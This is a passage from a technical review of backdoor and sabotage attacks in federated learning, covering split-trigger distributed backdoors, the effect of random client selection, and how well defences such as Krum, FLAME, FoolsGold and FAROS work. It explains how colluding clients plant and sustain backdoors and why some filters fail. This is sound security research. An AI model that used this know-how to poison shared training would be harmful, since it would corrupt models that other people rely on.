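DeMoA shrinks all entries at the same rate, including those of absent clients. A more obvious design would leave absent clients' entries unchanged and multiply an entry by $1-\alpha$ only when its client returns. Both designs give the same result on average, but in the second the shrinking depends on the random draw, which adds a variance of $\alpha^2 r(1-r)$ times the squared size of the old entry.

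The guarantee makes the standard assumptions that the loss is smooth, the noise in each gradient is bounded, and honest clients' gradients don't differ too much. The model then approaches a point where the gradient is small, with a lasting error proportional to the malicious fraction times $\zeta^2$. This error does not grow as participation falls, but training takes longer. Otsuka and colleagues consider this an improvement on earlier methods, including that of Malinovsky and colleagues.

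The proof also requires a low fraction of malicious clients. In a simplified example from Otsuka and colleagues, the limit is $1/(600(1-r))$, or about 0.19% at a participation rate $r$ of 10%. Five of the 25 clients in their experiments were malicious, and even one would have exceeded that limit. The results at 20% are therefore experimental evidence and do not illustrate the theorem.

The experiments with DeMoA are encouraging. Otsuka and colleagues trained the standard image network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs with 10% participation, five kinds of attack, and both similar and dissimilar data across clients. They used centred clipping, which limits how far each entry can move the result from the previous result and then averages. The standard methods collapsed under this rule. The momentum version of Malinovsky and colleagues' method remained mostly stable but was less accurate than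 DeMoA, a difference Otsuka and colleagues attribute to clipping. DeMoA was the most accurate method in most settings. It also outperformed ordinary momentum in a test without attackers at 50% participation, so the stored entries did not impair training there.

DeMoA did poorly with some other robust rules. Otsuka and colleagues explain that those rules cannot tolerate so many attackers among so few participants.

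A second test, on handwritten digits with 50% participation, is weaker evidence about how often attackers form a majority in a round. The curves for the standard methods end in the third pass, at the first such round. These rounds are expected about once in 2,200, so a run of 300 rounds has only about a 13% chance of containing one.

### What the remedies cost

Storing an entry for every client is impractical in a very large system. For a model with a million parameters at four bytes each, the entries take up 400 megabytes for 100 clients but 40 terabytes for ten million phones. The server would also have to run the robust rule over all ten million entries in every round.

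The age of the stored updates is a bigger problem than the space they take up. Otsuka and colleagues describe the stored entries as the most recent update from each client that has sent one. In the large system, the server would never receive an update from most phones, and most of the updates it did have would have been computed from a much earlier model. The proof avoids empty entries by having every client take part in the first round, which is impossible with ten million phones. If the entries started at zero instead, more than 90% would still be zero after 10,000 rounds. The median update for each parameter would then be zero, so the model would not change.

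However, a system of that size has little need for this remedy, because attackers practically never hold a majority. The risk is real in the small system of 100 clients, where each client returns often and little storage is needed. An even simpler remedy for very small systems is to fix the sample size. With 25 clients, five of them malicious, sampling 11 per round guarantees an honest majority. That is more than four times as many clients per round as in the 10% experiment, so the choice of remedy depends on whether communication or storage is more limited.

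All three approaches conflict with secure aggregation, because their robust rules need individual updates. DeMoA conflicts most, since its server keeps a separate record of each client's gradients throughout training. The plain-averaging variant of Malinovsky and colleagues' method is the closest to compatible. It needs only a sum of clipped changes in ordinary rounds, but its fresh starts still need a robust rule and therefore individual gradients.

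### Convergence does not rule out a backdoor

The theory behind all three approaches concerns sabotage in general. Allouah and colleagues call an algorithm resilient if it produces a model $\hat w$ with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla F(\hat w)\rVert^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $F$ is the average loss over the honest clients' data. The other two papers prove bounds of the same kind. These hold whatever the malicious clients send, which makes them strong guarantees that the model will learn its main task. But $F$ depends only on data that honest clients hold. A model can satisfy the condition exactly and still carry a backdoor that responds to a trigger found in none of their data.

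Suppose the parameter from the earlier example affects the output only when the trigger is present, and the backdoor needs it to be 0.80 instead of 0.50. Honest clients have no inputs with the trigger, so changing the parameter doesn't change their loss, and their gradient for it is zero at both values. A model that has converged with the parameter at 0.80 is as good as one at 0.50 by this definition.

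While honest clients are in the majority, a median protects this parameter, because the honest updates to it are all zero and so the median is zero too. The same mechanism removes rare but legitimate contributions, such as a word that only a few honest people type. Allouah and colleagues warn that filtering outliers may discard minority perspectives. Real backdoors also don't usually depend on parameters that honest clients never change. In addition, the definition of a robust rule allows an error up to a multiple of the honest updates' total variation, and an attacker can try to use that error to insert the backdoor.

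An attacker-majority round may therefore do more lasting harm through a backdoor than through sabotage. After sabotage, honest gradients point back towards a good model, and this correction lets a method that bounds the damage converge. In the example, no honest gradient pushes the parameter back from 0.80. Without that correction, limiting the damage in each attacker-majority round only slows the attacker, unless the total damage over all such rounds stays below what the backdoor needs. Later training partly corrects backdoors that overlap more with honest data, which is the forgetting measured in persistence experiments.

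None of the three papers reports an attack success rate for a backdoor. They measure loss or overall accuracy under attacks such as reversing the direction of updates, shifting updates slightly to avoid detection, or copying one honest client to make its data count for more. The closest attack to a backdoor is label flipping, in which malicious clients train on wrong labels, but it has no trigger. The results are good evidence that a server can still train a useful model under random selection, but only indirect evidence about backdoors.

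The remedies may even remove some of the protection that random selection gives against backdoors. In the system of 150 clients with 15 attackers, a sample of five contains no attackers in 59% of rounds, and honest training can weaken a backdoor in those rounds. With the recommended sample of 26, only 5% of rounds are free of attackers. DeMoA also keeps a malicious client's last contribution and uses it in every later round, shrinking it slowly until the server selects that client again. Attackers can no longer become a majority, but once the server has selected a few of them, every later round includes malicious contributions. A steady minority may achieve little against a median, but under centred clipping, the rule in DeMoA's main results, every stored contribution affects the average, so the malicious ones can pull the model slightly in the same direction each round. Otsuka and colleagues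 say they have not tested attacks designed to exploit the stored contributions, which would include a backdoor maintained in this way.

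## Whether colluding attackers must be selected together

An attacker who controls several clients can divide the work of planting a backdoor among them. Random selection would be a strong protection if this worked only when the server selected all of them in the same round. With four malicious clients among 100 and ten selected per round, the server selects all four together about once in 18,700 rounds. The experiments that made this kind of attack well known avoided the problem by selecting every attacker in every round.

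### Splitting a trigger among several clients

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proposed the best-known attack of this kind, the distributed backdoor attack. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as four short white bars near the corner of an image, and assigns one bar to each of four malicious clients. Each client adds only its own bar to some of its training images and gives those images the attacker's label. No client trains on the complete pattern, but the attacker later uses all four bars to set off the backdoor. For a model that predicts loan status, the trigger was a set of six input values split among three clients.

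They compared this with a single attacker who trains on the complete trigger, keeping the total number of altered pixels about equal. The split trigger succeeded more often and lasted longer. In one test on handwritten digits, each malicious client sent one enlarged update. Fifty rounds later, the split trigger still worked on 89% of inputs, compared with 21% for the single attacker's trigger.

In the repeated-attack tests, all the attackers took part in every round, and the server drew only the honest clients at random. Xie and colleagues say they did this to see the difference between the attacks quickly and to control for the effect of random selection. In their image tasks, 4 of the 100 clients were malicious, but they supplied 40% of the ten updates in every round, compared with an average of 4% under random selection. Forced selection therefore brought the pieces of the trigger together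 and also gave the attackers ten times as many updates.

### How random selection scatters the pieces

Under random selection, 65% of rounds in this system contain none of the four attackers, 30% contain one and 4.6% contain two. Only about one round in 360 contains three or more, so the pieces nearly always arrive one or two at a time.

When all the attackers use the complete trigger, any of them can start the backdoor, and the server selects at least one about every three rounds. With a split trigger, each piece is introduced only when the server selects the client that holds it, and it takes 20 rounds on average until all four clients have been selected at least once.

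The delays are much longer in the large system of ten million phones. If the attacker's thousand phones are divided evenly among four pieces, a malicious update still arrives about every 100 rounds, but each piece arrives about every 400. It takes about 830 rounds on average for all four pieces to arrive at least once. If the attacker has only four phones, the chance that the server selects each of them at least once within 10,000 rounds is about 1 in 12,000.

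Whether these delays matter depends on how long a piece's effect lasts in the model. Xie and colleagues tested this with enlarged updates by varying the number of rounds between pieces. Sending all the pieces in the same round worked poorly because the enlarged updates ruined the model's performance on its main task. Very long gaps also weakened the attack on loan and digit data, where the effect of the early pieces could fade before the last one arrived. On two photograph datasets, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, gaps from one round to 50 made little difference, but 50 rounds is only half the average wait between malicious updates in the large system.

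Researchers who design newer split-trigger attacks treat random selection as an obstacle. In *SADBA*, Feng, Lai and colleagues note that the server rarely chooses some malicious clients, so these contribute little to the backdoor. In their attack, the malicious clients selected in a round compare their progress, and those that have fallen behind adjust their training to catch up. The attackers must therefore be able to communicate during training.

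### Early tests under random selection

Fang and Chen drew clients at random, because a server that can't tell which clients are malicious can't guarantee that they are selected. The distributed attack then failed on Tiny-ImageNet, even though the server had no defence. But malicious clients also made up a much smaller share of each round than under forced selection, so the attack may have failed because the pieces of the trigger arrived in different rounds or because fewer of them arrived. Neurotoxin, which doesn't split its trigger, also failed on this dataset in the paper's tests with defences, which makes timing a less likely explanation.

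Dao and colleagues compared the split trigger with a fixed trigger of the same number of pixels, keeping the number of attackers equal. With random selection and no defence, the split trigger succeeded on 37.8% of photographs and the fixed trigger on 58.2%. On handwriting, the rates were 0.2% and 65.2%. They attribute the split trigger's lower success to the loss of simultaneous participation. They also say it becomes more successful and lasts longer when the attackers take part together again, but they give no figures.

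Those results show that splitting the trigger hurt the attack under random selection, but not that timing was the reason, because both triggers faced the same random draws. The handwriting result is especially hard to explain by timing, because the attack did far worse there than on photographs even though its pieces would have arrived more often if the malicious clients were divided evenly among the four pieces. A handwriting round contains three malicious clients on average, so each piece would then arrive in about every second round, compared with about every fourth on photographs.

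### Separating the split from the number of attackers

To separate these effects, an experiment has to vary the number of attackers, the split and the method of selection independently. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, did this in 875 training runs, some of them with defences. They used 100 clients, of which ten took part in each round, and compared three main attacks:

- One attacker trains on the complete trigger.
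- Four attackers all train on the complete trigger.
- Four attackers train on one piece each.

The runs in each comparison used the same clients, data and sequence of random draws. Comparing the first two attacks shows the effect of adding attackers, and comparing the last two shows the effect of splitting the trigger. Earlier studies usually compared the third attack with the first, which mixes the two effects. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of distributed and coordinated backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with a complete one used by the same attackers.

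Adding attackers raised the success rate in every pair of runs, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the task and network. The largest gains came from a variant with 14 attackers. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when the training of both versions could be tuned to the same extent.

Lian and colleagues also repeated the original test with enlarged updates, using photographs. After 100 honest rounds, the split trigger's success rate was 8.5 points higher than that of a single attacker with one turn, which agrees with the original finding. But when four attackers each used the complete trigger, their success rate was 22.8 points higher than that of the same single attacker. A single attacker with four turns came within about 6 points of the four attackers. The advantage therefore came mostly from sending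 four malicious updates instead of one.

Xie and colleagues had tried a similar check in their appendix. When they gave the single attacker as many turns as the distributed one, but a smaller share of poisoned examples in each, the split trigger did better on the loan and digit datasets and worse on both photograph datasets. They did not consider the comparison entirely fair, because the same client attacked several times.

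On small convolutional networks that classified digits and clothing, the split trigger scored up to 56 points lower than the complete one under random selection. This gap largely disappeared when the malicious clients trained longer on their own data. Dao and colleagues also used a small convolutional network, for handwriting, so their 0.2% may reflect too little training on each piece of the trigger rather than bad timing.

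The effect of splitting the trigger also depends on where the pieces are placed in the image. On photographs, after 100 honest rounds, splitting weakened the attack by 9.6 points when the pieces were close together, as in the original attack, but strengthened it by 16.6 points when they were in the four corners. Xie and colleagues had found that pieces in the corners worked badly. The results may conflict because they used one enlarged update per attacker, whereas the newer runs used repeated updates of ordinary size under random selection.

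### Random and forced selection with equal numbers of updates

Lian and colleagues also compared random with forced selection at the same expected total of 80 malicious updates. Under random selection, the attack lasted 200 rounds, and the four attackers together supplied an average of 0.4 updates per round. Under forced selection, all four took part in each of 20 rounds. The server then ran 100 rounds without them.

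The table gives attack success rates (%) for three of the six combinations of dataset and network, with no defence and with the pieces close together. Each figure is the average of five runs.

| Task and attack | Random, end of attack | Forced, end of attack | Random, 100 rounds later | Forced, 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Photographs, ResNet-18** | | | | |
| One attacker, complete trigger | 51.5 | 74.0 | 17.2 | 15.8 |
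| Four attackers, complete trigger | 87.0 | 92.0 | 53.2 | 32.0 |
| Four attackers, split trigger | 86.4 | 92.4 | 43.6 | 26.0 |
| **Photographs, VGG-11** | | | | |
| One attacker, complete trigger | 46.3 | 67.2 | 23.7 | 15.8 |
| Four attackers, complete trigger | 81.1 | 87.6 | 60.8 | 35.1 |
| Four attackers, split trigger | 75.4 | 87.2 | 44.3 | 27.3 |
| **Clothing, small convolutional network** | | | | |
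| One attacker, complete trigger | 29.9 | 41.8 | 19.0 | 11.5 |
| Four attackers, complete trigger | 94.4 | 98.5 | 79.3 | 43.7 |
| Four attackers, split trigger | 40.6 | 78.0 | 25.3 | 22.5 |

Colluding attackers don't need to be selected together. On photographs with the ResNet-18 network, the split trigger reached 86% under random selection, almost the same as the complete trigger, even though the server would almost never have selected all four attackers in one round.

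Selecting the attackers together helped the split trigger somewhat. With VGG-11, the split trigger trailed the complete one by 5.7 points under random selection and by 0.4 under forced selection. On clothing, the gap shrank from 54 points to 21, although the split attack worked well in some runs and hardly at all in others. This partly supports Dao and colleagues' explanation. But forced selection also fits the same updates into a tenth of the rounds, so the benefit may come from less time between the pieces of the trigger rather than from their arriving in the same round.

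Experiments with forced selection can overstate how well a backdoor attack works at first and understate how long it lasts. In all six combinations, the success rate at the end of the attack was at least as high with forced selection as with random selection, but 100 rounds later it was lower. For four attackers with the complete trigger on ResNet-18, the rate fell from 92% to 32% after forced selection, but only from 87% to 53% after random selection. This fits the finding in *STAIN-FL* that sparse poisoning makes a backdoor fade more slowly.

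Extra attackers also matter more when selection is random. On ResNet-18, going from one attacker to four added 35.5 points by the end of the attack when selection was random and 18.0 when it was forced. A lone attacker under random selection is absent from nine rounds in ten, which gives honest updates time to weaken the backdoor. Part of the difference probably comes from measuring at the end of the 200 rounds, when a lone attacker's latest update was nine rounds old on average, compared with about two rounds for a group of four.

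These runs cover only image triggers, and 4% of the clients were malicious, far above the estimates for phone networks. The average wait for a malicious update was about three rounds, so the results don't show what would happen to pieces that arrive hundreds of rounds apart.

### Why separate pieces can still work

If the model learned to respond only to the complete trigger, a missing piece would disable the backdoor. Lian and colleagues tested this by showing each model every combination of the four pieces, and found that no model needed all four. The most effective single piece typically achieved 86% of the complete trigger's success rate in models that had learned from separate pieces, and 19% in models that had learned from the complete trigger.

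The clients in a distributed attack are therefore planting several small backdoors that lead to the same output. An attacker whose partners are never selected may still get a working backdoor with a smaller trigger. The backdoors can also arrive in different rounds, because each can work by itself and the others add to its effect.

Some newer attacks give the colluding clients overlapping pieces of the trigger, so that the others still cover all of it when one client is absent. In the tests on photographs, the attack success rate after 100 honest rounds remained 10 to 14 points higher with overlapping pieces than with separate ones, and was about the same as with the complete trigger.

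### What a malicious fraction leaves out

Forced selection is a flaw when researchers report only the fraction of clients that are malicious, because two experiments with the same fraction can produce very different numbers of malicious updates. The table shows this for four attackers among 100 clients, with ten clients selected per round.

| How the attackers enter rounds | Malicious updates in 200 rounds |
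|---|---|
| All four in every round | 800 |
| Random selection | about 80 |
| One attacker in every tenth round | 20 |

The attacker in all three experiments could be described as controlling 4% of the clients, but that figure doesn't show how many malicious updates the server received. Sun and colleagues' matched schedule avoids this problem, but many researchers don't give enough detail for a reader to work out the number.

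Lian and colleagues examined fifteen papers from 2021 to 2025 that used the distributed attack to test a defence or to compare with a new attack. They chose papers from leading conferences, so the sample isn't a full survey. Four don't state how many clients carried out the attack, and eight don't state whether the attackers were forced into rounds or sampled. Only one states whether the attackers enlarged their updates.

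None of the eleven defence papers in the sample states that it drew its attackers at random. Eight do not describe their selection method, one placed attackers in every round, and two had every client take part. The four attack papers all describe their selection, and two of them, including Fang and Chen's, used random draws. A defence that fails against attackers in every round might still stop the same attackers when they appear a tenth as often, but readers cannot judge this from most of these papers.

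Most of the 19 attack studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed report how many clients the attacker controls but not how many malicious updates the server received in each round. Twelve of the studies don't measure the backdoor after the attack stops, so their high success rates may depend on continued poisoning.

To make future results comparable, Lian and colleagues ask researchers to report:

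- the number of attackers and how many of them actually took part in each round;
- the total number of malicious updates, their weight in the average, and the number of poisoned examples and altered pixels behind them;
- the result when the same attackers all use the complete trigger, with the same layout;
- the position of the pieces and the amount of training on each malicious client;
- the success rate of single pieces and of combinations of pieces;
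- the success rate after a period of honest rounds;
- accuracy on ordinary inputs at each of these points;
- the number of malicious updates that the defence let through;
- whether any single piece still works after the defence has acted.

The first item requires no extra experiments, because a simulation already has to record which clients it selects. Also publishing the rounds in which malicious clients were selected would show readers the gaps between malicious updates, which an average per round does not show.

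## How well defences work when clients are sampled

Few papers on defences state whether the server drew the attackers at random. Two of the studies already described did draw them at random. Dao and colleagues tested thirteen defences, and Lian and colleagues tested four. For photographs, both used 100 clients, ten per round, the same network (ResNet-18) and the same degree of variation in the clients' data, but their results for the same defence can differ widely.

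### What sampling makes harder

Sampling changes the number of attackers from round to round, so a server that removes a fixed number of updates will often remove too few or too many. Suppose a filter ranks the updates in each round perfectly, from most to least suspicious. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples 10 clients per round, the hypergeometric formula gives the following results.

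| Updates removed per round | Malicious updates that get through | Honest updates lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 4% |
| 2 | 7% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 22% |

These figures depend only on the random selection of clients, so a better ranking can't improve them. The sample-size theory addresses the same problem by making the rule tolerate far more attackers than an average round contains.

A third of rounds in the small system and 99% in the large system of ten million phones contain no attackers, so every update that a filter removes in those rounds is honest. In the large system, about one in every 10,000 updates the server receives is malicious. A detector that caught every malicious update and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest ones would flag about ten honest updates for each malicious one.

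The server also needs time to build a record of any one client. In the small system, a client returns about every ten rounds. In Dao and colleagues' handwriting task, which samples 30 of 3,550 clients per round, a client returns about every 118 rounds. In the large system, over 10,000 rounds, the server selects only about one phone in 200 more than once.

### Combining rules under repeated attack

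Dao and colleagues tested combining rules over 300 rounds of random client selection, with 10% of clients malicious. The table gives the average attack success rate (%) over the last 30 rounds. A3FL is the attack that optimises its trigger against the model. The last column gives ordinary accuracy on handwriting when the server trained with the rule from the start and nobody attacked.

| Rule | Photographs, fixed trigger | Photographs, A3FL | Handwriting, fixed trigger | Handwriting, A3FL | Accuracy without attack |
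|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2 | 96.9 | 65.2 | 60.1 | 74.8 |
| Median | 59.5 | 98.9 | 26.4 | 53.7 | 54.1 |
| Geometric median | 81.0 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.6 | 68.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 100.0 | 85.6 | 86.2 | 70.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 31.9 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 68.2 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 97.0 | 10.2 |
| Robust learning rate (RLR) | 11.3 | 64.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 27.9 |

To explain why the median and the trimmed mean failed on photographs, Dao and colleagues point to the small share of poisoned examples. It leaves malicious updates only slightly different from honest ones, so a median, which removes extreme values, does not filter them out. Unlucky draws are an unlikely explanation, because the chance that attackers held a majority in any of the 300 rounds was only about 1%.

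Several robust rules did worse than a plain average. On photographs, the server's learning rate may be part of the reason. Dao and colleagues set it to 0.1 for every defence that has such a setting, but don't say which defences do. The backdoor grew stronger under the trimmed mean than under the plain average, but then fell below 50% after 20 honest rounds instead of 263. A high learning rate also makes a backdoor stronger but quicker to fade. This explanation fits the handwriting results less well, because there the backdoor was stronger under the trimmed mean but lasted about as long as under the plain average.

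Krum did best against the fixed trigger while keeping most of the model's accuracy. It was much weaker against other triggers. Attacks using rare inputs succeeded 32.5% of the time on photographs and 96.5% on handwriting, and IBA, the attack with a trained trigger generator, succeeded every time on both tasks. IBA's patterns partly work on photographs even without poisoning, so a rule that only screens updates could not have stopped it completely.

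RLR checks how many updates agree on the direction of change for each parameter, and reverses the change when too few agree. The low attack success rates under RLR are misleading. On photographs, the fixed trigger's success rate averaged only 11.3% in the last 30 rounds of the attack, but it peaked at 100%, and after the attack stopped it was above 50% for 97 rounds. On handwriting, RLR held most attacks near zero, but a model trained with it from the start reached only 27.9% ordinary accuracy.

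### Filters that remove suspicious updates

Dao and colleagues also tested six detectors, which try to remove malicious updates before the server averages the rest. FLAME also clips the updates it keeps and adds noise. DeepSight examines how the clients' models behave, and RFLBAT compares updates after reducing them to a few dimensions. Multi-Krum works like Krum but averages several updates instead of keeping one. BackdoorIndicator plants a test task in the model before the server sends it out, and FLDetector compares each client's updates with its earlier ones.

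The first four columns of figures are percentages for photographs. The last column gives the false-positive rate in rounds without attackers. Dao and colleagues report this rate among their handwriting results but don't name the dataset.

| Detector | Flagged updates that were malicious | Malicious updates flagged | Success, fixed trigger | Success, A3FL | False positives, no attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
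| FLAME | 4.1 | 11.5 | 84.2 | 99.6 | 39.3 |
| DeepSight | 6.7 | 10.4 | 68.2 | 96.9 | 25.6 |
| RFLBAT | 26.3 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 93.8 | 7.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0 | 83.0 | 12.2 | 60.5 | 0.0 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7 | 66.6 | 81.6 | 17.2 | 99.1 |
| FLDetector | 40.0 | 20.0 | 51.9 | 93.5 | 5 |

Multi-Krum's result depends on information that a real server wouldn't have. Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, and it removed exactly that many. It therefore removed none in rounds without attackers, which guaranteed its false-positive rate of zero. The first two columns are equal because the number of updates flagged always matches the number of malicious ones. Even with this help, it caught only 26% of the malicious updates on handwriting.

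FLAME did worse than random flagging would have. In rounds with at least one attacker, about 1.5 of the ten updates are malicious on average, so random flagging would be right about 15% of the time, compared with 4.1% for FLAME. Its two percentages imply that it removed about four updates per round, nearly all of them honest. That would raise the attacker's share of the remaining updates from 15% to about 23%, which may explain why the backdoor was stronger with FLAME than without a defence.

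The ranking of the detectors depends on the data. On handwriting data, DeepSight flagged 93.7% of malicious updates from the fixed-trigger attack, and 58.1% of the updates it flagged were malicious.

*Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) explains why filters that look for outliers struggle when clients are sampled. The filter compares a new group of clients each round, and honest clients' updates can differ greatly because their data differ. In a test on photographs with one attacker and ten of 100 clients sampled per round, the malicious updates were slightly smaller than most honest ones. Honest clients with large and variable updates were the most likely to raise false alarms. A filter may therefore repeatedly exclude clients with unusual data while doing little harm to average accuracy.

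BackdoorIndicator tests each client's model separately instead of comparing clients with one another. The server teaches the model to give chosen labels to unrelated images, then checks whether each client's returned model still does so. A malicious client's backdoor tends to preserve this behaviour. But Li and colleagues point out that honest models also tend to put unfamiliar images into particular classes, which can look like the same behaviour. This may be why BackdoorIndicator flagged 99.1% of honest updates in rounds without attackers. Its 17.2% against A3FL is the lowest in that column, but a server that rejects nearly every update also barely changes the model.

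Li and colleagues propose a method in which the server plants a watermark, a hidden response of its own, in the model. A new backdoor tends to erase this watermark, so the server flags clients whose models have lost it.

### Why FLAME did better in another study

Lian and colleagues tested defences over 200 rounds of random selection from 100 clients, four of them malicious. The table gives the attack's success rate, in per cent, at the end of the attack. All four attackers used the complete trigger except in the column for the split trigger, where each used one piece. The last column shows how many malicious updates were included in the average in the tests with photographs and the complete trigger.

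| Defence | Digits | Clothing | Photographs | Photographs, split trigger | Malicious updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 94.4 | 87.0 | 86.4 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.2 | 1.4 | 9.4 | 3.0 | 5 |
| Clipping and noise | 0.4 | 66.2 | 71.5 | 60.7 | 100 |
| FLAME | 0.1 | 1.7 | 27.7 | 8.8 | 22 |
| FLTrust | 0.2 | 2.7 | 20.6 | 6.6 | 64 |

In this experiment, Multi-Krum was not given the number of attackers in each round. It always removed two of the ten updates, which was enough because only about one round in 360 contained three or more attackers. On average, about 1.6 of the removed updates were honest, which was 17% of the honest updates in a round. When attackers are this rare, Multi-Krum can use a fixed guess instead of the exact count.

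FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from its own clean data, in this case 100 images. It accepted most malicious updates but adjusted their size and weight. The split trigger evaded the filters no better than the complete one.

FLAME reduced the attack's success rate on photographs from 87.0% to 27.7%, but in Dao and colleagues' test the rate rose from 58.2% to 84.2%. The two attacks differed in several ways.

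| | Dao and colleagues | Lian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients among 100 | 10 | 4 |
| Average number of malicious updates | 300 in 300 rounds | 80 in 200 rounds |
| Poisoned examples in a batch of 64 | 20 | 5 |
| Malicious updates that FLAME let through | about 265 | about 17 |

The larger number of attackers explains only part of this gap. If FLAME had caught the same share of malicious updates in both studies, Dao and colleagues' server would have let through about 65 malicious updates instead of 265. FLAME may have caught a larger share in Lian and colleagues' photograph test because malicious clients there trained for six passes over their data while honest clients trained for two, possibly making the malicious updates easier to recognise.

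Software details also affect the results. Lian and colleagues' first version included the network's batch-normalisation statistics (running averages of its internal values) in the defences' calculations, and all 20 FLAME runs on photographs broke down within eight rounds. The results above come from a corrected version that left these statistics out. Neither study isolates the cause of the difference, so FLAME's success rate in one setting is a poor guide to its success rate in another. FLAME also reduced ordinary accuracy, from 85.7% without a defence to 81.5%.

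### Defences that need a client's history

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* proposed FoolsGold as a defence against fake clients. The server records each client's past contributions and gives less weight to clients whose records are very similar. This assumes that attackers with a common goal make more similar contributions than honest clients do.

Sampling weakens the assumption that malicious clients send similar updates. In the small system, 61% of the rounds with attackers contain only one. If the server compares only the clients present, a lone attacker's update has no other malicious update to match, while honest clients with similar data are given less weight. The malicious clients in Dao and colleagues' tests also had different data, which makes their updates less alike. FoolsGold raised the fixed trigger's success rate on both tasks. Without any attack, the model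 trained with FoolsGold had an accuracy of 10.2% on handwriting, which suggests that the defence also penalised honest clients for resembling one another.

FLDetector predicts each client's next update from stored information about earlier ones and flags clients whose updates repeatedly miss the prediction.

On photographs, where clients returned often, 40% of the updates that FLDetector flagged were malicious, and it caught 20% of the malicious ones. These figures were the same for all five attacks and would fit a single decision to remove five clients, two of them among the ten attackers. On handwriting, about 10.5% of flagged updates were malicious, roughly what random flagging would give when 10% of clients are malicious. Dao and colleagues ran that test for 100 rounds, during which about 79% of clients would take part once or not at all. Training before the attack may have supplied some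 earlier records, but evidently not enough for FLDetector to pick out the malicious clients.

### Adapting to each round: FAROS

*FAROS* tries to adjust the filter to the updates that arrive. The server first measures how much their directions vary, then raises the size of each entry in a normalised update to a power $\varphi_t$, keeping its sign. The power is

$$\varphi_t = 1 + (\varphi_{\max} - 1)\,e^{-\kappa D_t}$$

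where $D_t$ is the variation in round $t$, $\varphi_{\max}$ is the highest power allowed and $\kappa$ sets how quickly the power falls. When updates are very similar, $\varphi_t$ is high and exaggerates small differences. At a power of 2, for example, entries of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09, so their ratio grows from 3 to 9. When updates already vary a lot, the power stays near 1 to avoid excluding unusual honest clients.

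The server then finds a core group of clients whose updates are closest to all the others, averages their updates and keeps a set number of clients nearest to that average. This step requires an honest majority in every sample, because attackers who make up half the round or more can form the core group.

The tests drew 20 of 200 clients per round, for up to 500 rounds. If 10% of clients are malicious, the chance that the assumption fails at least once in 500 rounds is about 0.05%. At 20%, the chance is 51%, and at 30% the assumption fails in about one round in 25. The paper doesn't give the number of malicious clients in its tests, so readers can't tell which case applies.

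In the paper's results table for photographs, the defence reduces the success rate of model replacement from 65.2% to 0.5%. For an attack that uses rare inputs and limits the size of its updates, the rate falls from 63.7% to 2.7%, although the paper's text gives the lower figure as 4.67%. Other figures are also inconsistent, so the exact gains are uncertain. The paper does not test the defence against triggers optimised against the model, such as A3FL's.

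Sampling also makes the adaptive power less reliable, because the variation in a round depends partly on which honest clients the server draws. A change in $D_t$ may therefore not reflect a change in the attack. In a separate test, adding the adaptive power alone to an earlier method called Scope raised the rare-input attack's success rate from 6.0% to 8.2%. The defence improved only when the server also used the core group.

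### Voting among models trained on separate groups

Another approach is to draw groups of clients once, before training. In a defence that Cao and colleagues proposed in 2021, the server trains several models, each on its own random group of clients, and outputs the label that most of the models predict. A malicious client can influence only the models whose groups include it. If the server instead sampled from all clients in every round for each model, malicious clients would eventually influence nearly all the models.

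For groups of $s$ clients, the share of possible groups that contain at least one malicious client is

$$q = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-M}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}$$

In the worst case, every model trained on one of those groups switches its vote from the correct label to the attacker's, and each switch reduces the correct label's lead by two votes. The attacker therefore can't change the result if the correct label would otherwise lead by more than $2q$ of all votes. This guarantee holds whatever the malicious clients send. It also covers inputs with a trigger, provided that models trained without attackers classify those inputs correctly. Robust aggregation theory gives no such guarantee against backdoors.

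With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, groups of ten offer no protection, because 67% of them contain an attacker. With groups of five, the share falls to 42%, but the correct label still needs a lead of 83 percentage points. With four malicious clients instead of ten, a lead of 38 points is enough. Because there are about 75 million possible groups of five, a server could train models for just a random sample of them, but the guarantee would then hold with high confidence instead of certainty.

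In the large system, only 1% of groups of 100 phones contain an attacker, so a lead of two points is enough for the guarantee. But each model would learn from just 100 phones. The guarantee disappears once groups exceed about 6,900 phones, because more than half of the groups then contain an attacker. Google's Japanese keyboard model learned from 8.5 million phones. Training many models on small groups also uses more resources, and a phone would have to run all of them to make one prediction. However, the server never needs to inspect an individual update, so this approach can work with secure aggregation.

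### Repairing the model after training

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) proposes a defence that repairs the model after training and leaves the training rounds unchanged. Each client ranks the units in one layer of the network by how strongly they respond to its own data. The server combines the rankings, or has clients vote on which units to keep, and removes the least active units until accuracy starts to fall. It then sets unusually large positive or negative weights in that layer to zero.

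Removing inactive units was not enough by itself, because some backdoors used the same units as ordinary images. In 18 tests with handwritten digits, it brought the attack success rate below 10% in only five with rankings and seven with votes. Changing extreme weights as well worked better. On pictures of clothing, the two steps together reduced the average attack success rate from 99.7% to 1.9%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 88.1% to 82.5%. Further training recovered most of the lost accuracy, but attackers could take part in it, and their success rate rose to 6.4%.

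Most of these tests used ten clients, all of which took part in every round. Wu and colleagues also ran one experiment with 50 clients, five of them malicious, and drew 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 per round to train a digit-recognition model. The repair greatly reduced the backdoor's success rate at every sample size, and the curves were similar, even though sample size changes how often attackers are present or in the majority during training. With five clients per round, 58% of rounds contain no attackers and about one in 209 has an attacker majority. With 25, only 2.5% contain no attackers and an attacker majority is impossible.

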